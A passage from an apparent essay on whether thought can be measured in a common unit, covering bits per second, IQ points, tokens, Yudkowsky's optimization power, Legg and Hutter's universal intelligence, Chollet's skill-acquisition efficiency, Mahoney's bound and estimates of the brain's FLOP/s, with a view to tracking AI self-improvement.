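They wanted to explain why people use so little of what their senses take in, which they estimated at about a billion bits per second. A tenfold spread between tasks hardly matters next to a hundred-million-fold gap, but it matters a great deal to anyone checking whether a new AI system is 10% better than the last. The range is wider still if other mental functions are included. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, found that cognitive control, which selects what reaches the conscious mind, has a capacity of only 3 to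 4 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister acknowledge that a count of information has no definite value until someone sets a task. Recording a toe scratch in microns instead of centimetres gives more possible actions, and so a higher entropy. A typing task determines what counts as information, because pressing a different key changes the text and pressing the same key a millisecond later doesn't.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told The New York Times (2024) that including them would produce "a vastly higher bit rate". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises a published comment in which he and J. Andrew Pruszynski argue that unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most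 of a person's information.

Zheng and Meister replied to a different objection about unconscious processing, that the brain absorbs far more from its surroundings than people can report. They cited kittens raised among vertical stripes. Even if the kittens' brains adapted perfectly to seeing orientations within 40 degrees instead of 180, the change would amount to only about two bits. That may answer a claim about unconscious learning, but it doesn't address the control of walking. Sauerbrei found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, so his objection doesn't change the estimate for deliberate choices, the behaviour closest to what people usually mean by thinking.

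Even for deliberate choices, the estimate measures how fast they show up in behaviour. Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that an internal stream of plans or meanings could be faster, and that nobody has yet measured how fast such a stream might be.

The number of bits in an output also doesn't reflect how hard it was to produce. Suppose a physicist spends a year of 2,000 working hours on a paper of 3,000 words. At five characters a word and one bit a character, the paper contains 15,000 bits, so the physicist produces about 0.002 bits per second. A typist copies the paper in 25 minutes, at 10 bits per second. By this measure, the typist works about 4,800 times as fast as the physicist, even though the text is identical. The physicist presumably made many other choices, but they don't appear in the finished paper.

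Zheng and Meister like bits per second partly because the unit applies equally to neurons, people and machines. Its weakness is clearest in machines. A network that sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common categories extracts about 10 bits from each one. Sorting 1,000 pictures a second without mistakes would give it a rate of 10,000 bits per second, a thousand times the typist's. Richard Kennaway noted in a comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (MinibearRex, 2012) that any score in bits per second rises in proportion to clock speed, yet speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold wouldn't make it intelligent.

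### IQ points

An IQ score gives a person's position among people of the same age. Test publishers give the questions to a large sample, rank the results and fit the ranks to a bell curve. By convention, the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About one person in 44 scores 130 or higher, which is at least two standard deviations above the average, and about one in 740 scores 145 or higher.

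Ratios of IQs have no meaning because the average of 100 is a convention. Two people with IQs of 130 and 65 would score 70 and about 27 on another scale psychologists use, which has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The first person's score is twice the second's on the IQ scale but 2.6 times the second's on the other. Similarly, an IQ of 200 would mean that only about one person in 76 billion scores as high, not that the person is twice as intelligent as average. No test publisher could establish that rarity with some eight billion people alive.

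Early IQs were ratios of ages. The tester divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 200. This doesn't work for adults. A forty-year-old who performed like a typical eighty-year-old would also score 200, even though typical eighty-year-olds don't outperform typical forty-year-olds.

IQ points can't be added together, since two people with IQs of 100 don't make one with an IQ of 200. They also track improvement poorly, because publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they update a test. James Flynn found that Americans' performance on IQ tests had risen by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, but the reset scores hide this. A population of AI systems scored against itself would always average 100, however fast it improved. Scoring the systems against people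 instead would show progress only until they answered every question correctly.

### Steps and tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the number of tokens seems to measure how much thinking they did. Developers already charge customers by the token. However, each developer decides how to divide text into tokens, so the same sentence may contain 20 tokens for one model and 26 for another.

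A more serious problem is that one step can replace many. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions. Someone who knows that the sum is *n*(*n* + 1)/2 needs one addition, one multiplication and one division. Both methods give 5,050, but if we measure thought by counting steps, the slower method involves 33 times as much. If the count includes finding and proving the formula, the quicker method may take more steps for the first sum, but fewer in total once the formula has been used many times.

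Mathematics is full of such shortcuts. A definition or theorem gives a short name to a long argument, and later proofs use the name. Xie and Alanwar describe a study of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, by Aksenov and colleagues. As definitions build on other definitions, their fully expanded length grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the length mathematicians write stays roughly constant. Chess masters similarly remember positions in larger chunks than beginners do. If each chunk counts as one step, a master's step contains more than a beginner's.

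Speech has the same problem, but linguists can correct for it by using the predictability of each syllable to estimate how much information it carries. Speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, because faster languages pack less information into each syllable. A language spoken at eight syllables a second with 4.9 bits in each conveys as much as one spoken at five syllables a second with 7.8 bits in each, but counting syllables would rank the first 60% higher. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate how much reasoning a token contains. Predictability wouldn't measure it, because a surprising token can be nonsense.

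Some models reason in internal numbers or images instead of writing out their reasoning, and Xie and Alanwar report that such models beat written reasoning on several tasks. Even when models do write out their reasoning, the token count can fall as they improve. If one version needs 5,000 tokens to solve a problem and its successor needs 500, the successor has improved, but measured in tokens it did a tenth of the thinking.

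### When a local exchange rate is enough

A useful unit may not need conditions this strict. James Watt rated steam engines in horsepower, though horses differ in strength and get tired. The unit was useful because his customers wanted engines for jobs such as pumping water, where they could compare the weight lifted, the height and the time. By the same reasoning, a unit of thought needs only a stable exchange rate within one kind of work.

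Experiments have measured such rates. In 1952 W. E. Hick asked people to respond to one of several lamps and varied the number of lamps. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains that reaction time rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of choices, so people gained information at a constant rate however hard the choice was. Later experiments put the rate at about 5 bits per second, so doubling the number of lamps adds about a fifth of a second to the reaction time. Paul Fitts found a similarly steady rate for quick, accurate arm movements, which Zheng and Meister put at 10 to 12 bits per second. Each rate works well for its own task, but the rates differ even between these two simple tasks.

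Exchange rates also work for office tasks. Suppose a clerk settles 500 insurance claims a month and a program settles 5,000 with the same error rate. The program does the work of ten clerks, and two copies do the work of twenty, because the claims don't depend on one another. The copies are identical, so either can replace the other. The rate holds as long as the mix of claims stays the same. If the company gives the program all the routine claims, the clerks are left with the difficult ones, and 500 claims a month is no longer a fair measure of a clerk's work.

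Some of the work of building AI resembles settling claims. For example, engineers fix many separate software faults and can test whether each fix works. An hour of a model's work could be worth a fairly steady number of engineer-hours, as long as the model version doesn't change and the faults stay similar. That would be enough to plan a budget or compare two suppliers.

Choosing which experiment to run next is much less like settling claims. Later choices depend on earlier results, and one good choice can be worth more than a hundred mediocre ones. Recursive self-improvement also changes the model. If version 2 fixes faults three times as fast as version 1, a manager can count each of its hours as three version 1 hours. But if version 2 also designs an experiment that version 1 couldn't have designed in any amount of time, no number of version 1 hours would equal that work.

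## Can a mathematical definition of intelligence supply the unit?

Working hours and IQ points depend on facts about people. Some researchers have instead tried to define intelligence mathematically, so that one formula would apply to a person, an animal or a machine. Their proposals measure how unlikely a mind's achievements are, how well it does across all possible environments, how efficiently it learns, or how complex it becomes.

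### Optimization power

In two blog posts from 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky described a powerful mind as one that brings about outcomes it prefers and that would hardly ever happen by chance. To measure its optimization power, we rank all the possible outcomes by the mind's preferences and find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved:

optimization power = −log<sub>2</sub>(outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all possible outcomes)

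Suppose an engineer can choose from 1,024 pump designs and picks the eighth best. Eight designs, including the chosen one, are at least that good. That is one in 128, so the choice is worth 7 bits. The best design would be worth 10 bits and the worst 0.

The number of bits corresponds to an amount of blind search, which doubles with each extra bit. The best of *N* random tries typically falls around the top 1/*N* of the designs, so *N* tries yield about log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. Random picking would take roughly 128 tries to get 7 bits, 1,024 to get 10 and a million to get 20.

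Bits from separate choices also add up, as a unit of thought would have to. If the engineer also picks the eighth best of 1,024 motors, a random pair would do as well on both only once in 128 × 128 = 16,384 attempts, which is 14 bits.

However, the logarithm is optional. *Optimization* first defines optimization power as an improbability, then gives bits as an alternative. A program that gains one bit with each version improves linearly in bits but exponentially in the number of blind tries it replaces. Similarly, the returns to blind search grow logarithmically with the work when measured in bits, as in the fizzle argument, but proportionally when measured in tries.

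### The list of outcomes and the ranking

Suppose the engineer's catalogue gains 7,168 designs, all worse than the eighth best, and the engineer picks the same pump as before. That pump is now the eighth best of 8,192, or one in 1,024, so the choice is worth 10 bits instead of 7, even though the pump is no better and may have been no harder to find.

Most real design problems don't come with a list of possible outcomes. Yudkowsky's example was a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. He noted that hardly any arrangement of those atoms is a car, and that most ways of rearranging just the parts of the air conditioner would give a worse car. Either set of arrangements could serve as the list of outcomes, but they would give enormously different numbers of bits.

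We can avoid counting outcomes by using the probability that an equally good one would have come about anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023), a blog post that compares several ways of defining the amount of optimization, uses this version. It partly accounts for circumstances. A commenter on the post noted that getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, so it should require more optimization there. But the commenter thought that finding the right default probabilities was "the entire problem", because it means working out what makes some tasks harder than others.

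The score also depends on how outcomes are ranked. The same commenter was reluctant to credit someone with great optimization power just for being perfectly happy watching television at home. If an AI system designed a computer chip that was the best of a million designs for speed but average for energy use, it would score 20 bits if the designs were ranked by speed and 1 bit if they were ranked by energy use.

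A small target also isn't always hard to hit. Suppose the task is to fill a page with 3,000 copies of the letter *a*. Only one of the 26<sup>3,000</sup> possible pages of letters is correct, so a one-line program scores about 14,100 bits. A program that writes a good story of the same length scores less, because there are many good stories.

In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader similarly objected that finding the highest point in a landscape with one hill seems to take less power than finding it among many hills, even if the target is equally small. Yudkowsky answered that difficulty depends on who is searching, since one mind may be unable to solve a problem that another solves with a short program. He wanted a measure that leaves out the method of search, and thought that capturing people's sense of what is impressive would take a more complicated definition built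 on top of it.

That position is consistent, but it makes the measure less useful for studying self-improvement, where the difficulty for a particular searcher determines how much work the next version will take.

We can also credit an achievement in more than one way. Yudkowsky noted that building Deep Blue was a one-time effort for its programmers, while the machine had to find good moves in every game. Suppose one version of an AI writes a chip-design program that produces 1,000 designs worth 20 bits each. We could credit the program with 20,000 bits, or credit the AI with however many bits it took to write the program. If we add the two, we count some of the same work twice.

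### Resources, wealth and breadth

A solved Rubik's cube is one arrangement out of about 2<sup>65</sup>, so solving it scores 65 bits however long it takes. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if time and resources don't count, trying every possibility is usually the best method.

Yudkowsky had already proposed, in his post, dividing optimization power by the resources used. He was responding to a senior AI researcher who had suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky objected that these are costs. He quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said people should think of lines of code as lines spent, not lines produced.

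The division is harder than it looks. Suppose three people search the original catalogue of 1,024 pumps. One picks a design at random, one uses engineering knowledge to narrow the search, and one tests every design.

| Method | Designs tried | Bits | Bits per try | Blind tries replaced per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random pick | 1 | 1.4 on average | 1.4 | 1 |
| Guided search, finds the eighth best | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 12.8 |
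| Exhaustive search, finds the best | 1,024 | 10 | 0.01 | 1 |

A random pick scores above zero on average because only the worst design is worth 0 bits. Measured in bits per try, it is twice as efficient as the guided search, since the first few bits always take the fewest tries. The last column gives a more sensible result. The guided search does as well in 10 tries as blind search would in about 128, so each guided try is equivalent to about 12.8 blind ones. But that column uses improbabilities instead of their logarithms, so whether the guided search is more efficient than guessing here depends on the scale. As a different correction, Yudkowsky also suggested measuring how much earlier cognitive work it took to make an equally good result possible with the same resources or fewer.

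The economist Robin Hanson asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. An heir with ten million dollars can get a better house than a talented architect with ten thousand. Another commenter suggested that wealth is a way to outsource intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that engineers designed. Luck can also produce unlikely successes in the short run. Ten winning bets on red in a row at roulette have a probability of about one in 1,350 and would score more than 10 bits, although roulette involves no skill. Repeating the test would reveal that the gambler had been lucky, but it would not distinguish the heir's wealth from intelligence.

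Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He told Hanson that he didn't equate it with optimization power in any one area, and he set out the definition more fully in 2013. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Cross-domain" refers to this wider ability and excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. "Efficient" separates human engineering from natural selection, which also solves problems in many domains but takes far more time and material.

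Measuring efficiency solves the problem of the heir if money counts as a resource. Measuring breadth alone doesn't, because money is useful in nearly every domain. But neither term has a formula. We would need a weight for each domain to compare a system that scores 30 bits at chip design and 5 at persuasion with one that scores 15 at each, and an exchange rate between dollars, hours and FLOP to compare their efficiency.

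It can also be hard to decide whose power we are measuring. A reader of *Optimization* wrote that he might build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but could probably manage only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky answered that this was one reason he wrote of "optimization processes" instead of "optimizers", since it takes an economy and a history of science to produce a nuclear power plant. An AI company is also such a process. Its current model, engineers and chip suppliers all help produce its next model, so measuring the whole process wouldn't tell us how much the current model contributed.

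### Bits and the historical record

By 2013 Yudkowsky had doubts about using his definition to study an intelligence explosion. He wrote that he had invented it for other purposes, and that the narrowness of the target a search hits doesn't correspond very directly to most of what people can observe in history. The historical record includes transistor counts, drug approvals and chess ratings, but not the number of possible chips that would have been at least as good as the one Intel sold.

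Even where counting is possible, bits can be a poor guide to results. Suppose a chess position has 32 legal moves, so the best one is worth 5 bits and the second best is worth 4. A grandmaster who plays the best move 70% of the time and the second best otherwise averages 4.7 bits a move. A program that plays the best move 95% of the time and the second best otherwise averages 4.95. The difference is only a quarter of a bit a move, but over a game it could easily be enough for the program to win.

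One reason is that the measure uses only the order of the outcomes. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, achieving the second best of three outcomes is worth about 0.6 bits, whether that outcome is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The post raises the question of whether optimization could get a standard measure, as information did when Claude Shannon's theory replaced a vague idea with a quantity in bits.

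To measure how much better one outcome is than another, we need a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Utilities form an interval scale, like temperatures, so we can multiply them all by a positive number or add a constant without changing the preferences they describe. A good measure of optimization should give the same answer after such a change.

The post tries replacing the share of outcomes with a share of utility. It measures utility from the worst outcome and calculates how much of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 5 and 10. The best one supplies 10 of the 15 points, or two thirds, so achieving it is worth about 0.6 bits. Now add a disaster with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening. With utility measured from the disaster, the best outcome supplies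 1,010 of 3,015 points, or about a third, so achieving it is worth about 1.6 bits.

So an impossible event can change the score, which is a serious defect. The post says that such an event could make the score arbitrarily low, but under its definition as worded, a bad enough disaster raises the score towards the one Yudkowsky's original measure would give.

John Wentworth's version converts utilities into probabilities and expresses the result in bits. The post shows that the difference in bits between two actions is just their difference in expected utility. Doubling every utility therefore doubles this difference without changing the preferences, so this version has no fixed unit. The post ends without a measure that meets its requirements.

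Keeping only the ranking makes it hard to evaluate a system over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers how to score a series of states when we know only their order. Ranks can't be summed or averaged, so the score has to come from one state, such as the worst or the median. A self-improving system with ten generations would then be judged by only one of them.

### Universal intelligence

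The best-known formula for intelligence does specify which tasks to include and how much each one counts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and concluded that most of them describe an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this idea into a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

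Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here π (pi) is the agent, the system whose intelligence we are measuring. Each μ (mu) is an environment, such as a maze, a card game or a market. *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. This favours agents that give more weight to simple explanations of what they observe.

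*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) lists some attractions of the formula. The formula gives a continuous score, so it should reveal gradual progress, unlike the pass-or-fail Turing test, in which a machine tries to imitate a person. It also makes no reference to human beings. The highest scorer is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable explanation of what it has seen so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

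The weights add up to at most 1, so the score can't exceed 1, which limits proportional growth. If people score 0.5, then by this measure no machine can be more than twice as intelligent as a person, and a series of machines that each score 10% more than the last must end by the seventh generation. But the limit comes from the scale, as it does for the percentage of correct answers on a test. A machine that moved from 0.90 to 0.91 might gain the ability to do something it couldn't do at all before.

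Gains on a single complex task barely change the score. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long has a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup>, so an agent that went from complete failure to perfection in it would raise its score by less than 10<sup>−30</sup>. A realistic simulation of AI research would surely need a much longer program. Complex environments are so numerous that together they can affect the score, but a system that had become superb at designing AI and nothing else would score hardly any higher than before.

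Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. In the 2006 paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter expected more manageable measures of complexity to lead to practical tests. The 2011 paper took a step toward such tests by testing simple learning programs on a sample of randomly generated environments. Some algorithms also approximate AIXI and improve with more computation, but *From AGI to ASI* reports that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for linear improvements in intelligence.

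### The reference machine

A program's length also depends on its programming language, so Kolmogorov complexity is relative to a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Suppose two agents, A and B, face just three environments, and we calculate the environments' weights using two reference machines.

| Environment | Reward to A | Reward to B | Shortest program on machine 1 (bits) | Shortest program on machine 2 (bits) |
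|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Card game | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Auction | 0.2 | 1.0 | 6 | 3 |

On machine 1 the maze has a weight of 1/4 and the auction 1/64, so A scores 0.28 and B scores 0.27. On machine 2 A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.36. Each agent behaves the same way in both cases, but A ranks as more intelligent on machine 1 and B on machine 2. Changing the machine can therefore distort a comparison more than switching from scores to logarithms, which preserves the ranking.

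The choice of universal machine can greatly change an environment's weight. The usual defence of an arbitrary choice is that any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so the choice changes each program's length by no more than a fixed number of bits. That difference is small relative to the length of a very long program, but an environment's weight halves with each extra bit, so even a 20-bit interpreter can change the weight by a factor of about a million. *From AGI to ASI* grants that the choice may matter in practice, although theorists often treat it as irrelevant in the limit.

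Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion that researchers could adopt a rule for choosing the reference machine, such as taking the universal machine with the fewest states. This would let everyone calculate the same number, if they could calculate it, but it wouldn't show that the resulting weights reflect what matters in the world. Hibbard also notes that AIXI is sure to get the top score only if it and the measure use the same reference machine.

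In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter himself considered reference machines on which very short programs describe environments that stop all reward as soon as the agent departs from a chosen way of behaving. Those environments dominate the sum, so an agent that always behaves in the chosen way scores close to the maximum, however badly it does in other environments. They concluded that this kind of intelligence is entirely subjective, meaning that it depends on the choice of machine.

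### Skill-acquisition efficiency

An AI system can do well on a task because it learns quickly or because its developers gave it an enormous amount of practice. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that only the first is intelligence. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a fixed task. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula averages the following quantity over a chosen range of tasks:

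skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it gets from training. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the training material. Chollet expressed all three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at a game, the one that needed less information from practice is more intelligent. Ordinary test scores don't show this difference, because both programs score the same. *From AGI to ASI* makes the related point that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's whole design and training method, not with the finished model.

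Chollet's definition depends on Kolmogorov complexity too, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Someone must also choose the range of tasks and assign each one a value. Chollet's ARC is a set of visual puzzles that give the solver only a few examples of each rule. It is a useful test of quick learning, but its score is the percentage of puzzles solved, which does not measure intelligence as his formula defines it.

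Recursive self-improvement adds a further difficulty, because a successor can inherit what its predecessor learned. Suppose version 1 begins with priors of 0.1, gains experience of 0.3 in training and masters a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. If mastery counts as 1, its score is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25. Version 2 begins with everything version 1 learned, so its priors are 0.4. It learns nothing new from the same training material, so its experience is 0. Its score is also 1.25, although it could do the task without further training.

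By this definition, version 2 is no more intelligent than version 1. Anyone tracking whether AI research is speeding up would still want to measure the difference between them. Much of human progress also comes from inherited knowledge, and a generation of AI systems that began with all the skills of the last one could do far more research even if it learned no faster.

Chollet's denominator also measures information but not computation. He acknowledged that one could measure efficiency in computation, time or energy instead. A system that learned a game from ten examples but took a year of a data centre's time would score very well on his formula, yet it might be too slow to contribute much to its own improvement.

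### Mahoney's bound

Algorithmic complexity has also been used to measure self-improvement. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list for a simulation in which agents make themselves more intelligent. The agents had to work everything out for themselves, so he ruled out outside information on how to improve, and also random changes followed by selection according to someone else's test.

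Mahoney later proved a limit on such a system. Suppose a program runs on an isolated computer and makes no random choices. Anyone who knows the original program and the number of steps it has run can reproduce its current state exactly, just by running the original for that many steps. A description of the current state therefore needs only the original program and one number. It takes about log<sub>2</sub> *t* bits to write down the number *t*, so

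*K*(state after *t* steps) ≤ *K*(original program) + log<sub>2</sub> *t* + a small correction

If self-improvement means an increase in Kolmogorov complexity, it can't be faster than logarithmic in the number of steps a program runs, no matter how clever the program is. After a trillion steps, the program may have gained about 40 bits of complexity, and running it a million times longer would add only about 20 more.

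The proof is sound, but its conclusion applies only to a program that receives nothing from outside. Real AI systems read documents, run experiments and learn from users. One gigabyte of new data could add as many as eight billion bits. Ignoring the correction term, an isolated program would need at least 2<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> steps to gain that many.

Even in isolation, complexity isn't what we want to measure. Take a program that learns chess by playing against itself, with a fixed random seed. Before training it plays terribly, and afterwards it may beat every human player. Its network may contain millions of numbers, but the rules of chess, the training code and the number of training steps are enough to reproduce them all, so its Kolmogorov complexity has hardly changed. The program gained the ability to find good moves quickly, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how long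 a program runs.

Yudkowsky discussed challenges of this kind in *Complexity and Intelligence*, another post from 2008. Yudkowsky replied in 2013 that powerful technology doesn't require such growth, but also identified an ability that the bound does limit, predicting the Busy Beaver sequence. Roughly, this sequence gives the longest time that a program of each size can run if it eventually stops. The numbers grow faster than any program can calculate, and a system of a given complexity can predict them only for programs up to about its own size. To predict more, it would have to become more complex.

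But he thought even a galaxy-spanning civilization probably couldn't get very far along the sequence, so a limit on this ability matters little in practice.

### Current use

Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with twelve others, so the paper is a good guide to what their formula can do today. It considers how AI might progress from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks, to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It uses the Legg-Hutter score to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum with AIXI at the top. But it calls this use "not literal", and it doesn't give the score of any person or machine, or the scores at which AGI and ASI begin.

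For ASI, it instead offers a comparison with human work. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and take perhaps a tenth of the time. This is easier to picture than a sum over all computable environments, but it marks only one point on the continuum and doesn't measure how far a system has come or how far it has left to go.

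The paper also acknowledges that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for systems that have to be useful in the real world. One remedy is to limit the sum to tasks of present or future human interest, but this brings back the problem of choosing the tasks. A system may also surpass people at some tasks while failing at others, even if its overall score rises smoothly.

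Forecasters who need a number for intelligence sometimes assume a scale. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* represents capability as a position between a reference state at 0 and an effective frontier at 1, with AGI at 0.50 and ASI at 0.80. It sets the speed of its baseline case, which has no self-improvement, so that AGI arrives in 2050, the median date in a survey of experts. AGI therefore takes 24 years from the 2026 start, and ASI takes four times as long, or 96 years, so it arrives 72 years after AGI. Forecasters can use the model to explore how feedback would shorten that interval, but the positions of AGI and ASI are assumptions, and no measurement links them to anything a machine can do.

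## How much computation does a human brain perform?

Nobody can calculate a person's score on Legg and Hutter's formula, but many researchers have estimated how much computation a human brain performs. A brain has no literal speed in FLOP/s, because its cells exchange electrical and chemical signals and don't execute floating-point instructions. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is the speed at which a computer would have to calculate to do what a brain does.

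AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies AI forecasts, found published estimates ranging from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP/s. They differ partly because some are for matching what a brain can do and others are for simulating its biology.

### Matching a brain or simulating one

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith's examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a scientific paper within a week. Only the inputs and outputs matter, so the computer may do the task differently from the brain. He consulted more than 30 experts for the study, which he wrote for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy.

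He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. We can work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, and that many would be enough, though a better design might need far fewer. But if someone asks how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to, we can't give a definite answer until they explain what they want to know.

Simulating a brain means copying its parts and how they interact, and the cost depends on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated it for many levels, including these:

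| What the simulation models | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Individual neurons and their electrical pulses | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Electrical behaviour within neurons | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| The chemistry of metabolism as well | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought the right level was between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup>. That range spans a factor of ten million, and the participants may not be typical of neuroscientists.

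Simulating a machine's parts can take far more computation than matching its performance. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> transistors and runs at about 10<sup>9</sup> clock ticks a second. If we didn't understand the chip and allowed one FLOP per transistor per tick, we would estimate that it performs 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10<sup>14</sup>, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Estimates of the brain's computation that count its parts could be too high for the same reason.

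A simulation can also leave out something essential. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations, and a shortage of FLOP/s didn't seem to be the main obstacle. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a post that draws on a 2025 review of the field, divides the work into scanning a brain and modeling how its parts function, and emulation needs the model even if the scan is perfect.

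### Counting synaptic events

The most common way to estimate the brain's FLOP/s starts from synapses, the junctions between neurons. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The method multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

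The brain has about 100 billion neurons, with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses in total. Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay shortly after death.

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the average must be much lower because spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith therefore assumes 0.1 to 1 spike per second, whereas many earlier estimates assumed 10 or 100.

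The number of FLOP needed to model a spike depends on which of its effects matter. If the spike only raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, a computer needs one addition. But the effect also grows and fades over some milliseconds, and one estimate is that modelling this takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith uses 100 as his upper figure to allow for other complications.

| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
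|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> | 10,000 |

FLOP per spike contributes as much to the spread as the other two factors combined. It is also the one that biologists can't settle just by counting more carefully, because it depends on which details of a synapse affect the brain's performance.

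The estimate depends even more on counting computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, an assumption that isn't in the table. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each synapse needs 1,000 updates a second rather than 0.1 to 1. At 1 to 100 FLOP per update, the total becomes 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, and the low end of that range equals the highest figure in the table.

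Synapses also change in strength as the brain learns. Researchers disagree about how this works, and Carlsmith considers it one of the largest uncertainties. His best guess is that learning also takes at most about 100 FLOP per spike, which would leave the range unchanged. One reason is that common methods of training artificial networks take only about twice as much computation per step as running them. Another is that ordinary signalling uses more than half of the neocortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else.

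The brain also sends signals in other ways. Some chemicals spread slowly through the space between cells and affect whole groups of neurons. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons and seem to process some information, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith doubts that these processes add much to the brain's total computation.

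The estimate could also be too high. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity that a computer could store as a single number. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. If that holds across the brain, a computer might not need to model each neuron separately.

Many published estimates multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate in this way and differ mainly in the numbers they use. Agreement among them isn't independent confirmation, because a flaw in the method would make them all wrong.

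### How complicated is one neuron?

Counting synaptic events leaves out the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation might have to check each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second. The amount of computation this takes depends on how complicated a neuron is.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons |
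|---|---|---|
| Unit in an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Izhikevich model, which uses two equations | 13,000 | about 10<sup>15</sup> |
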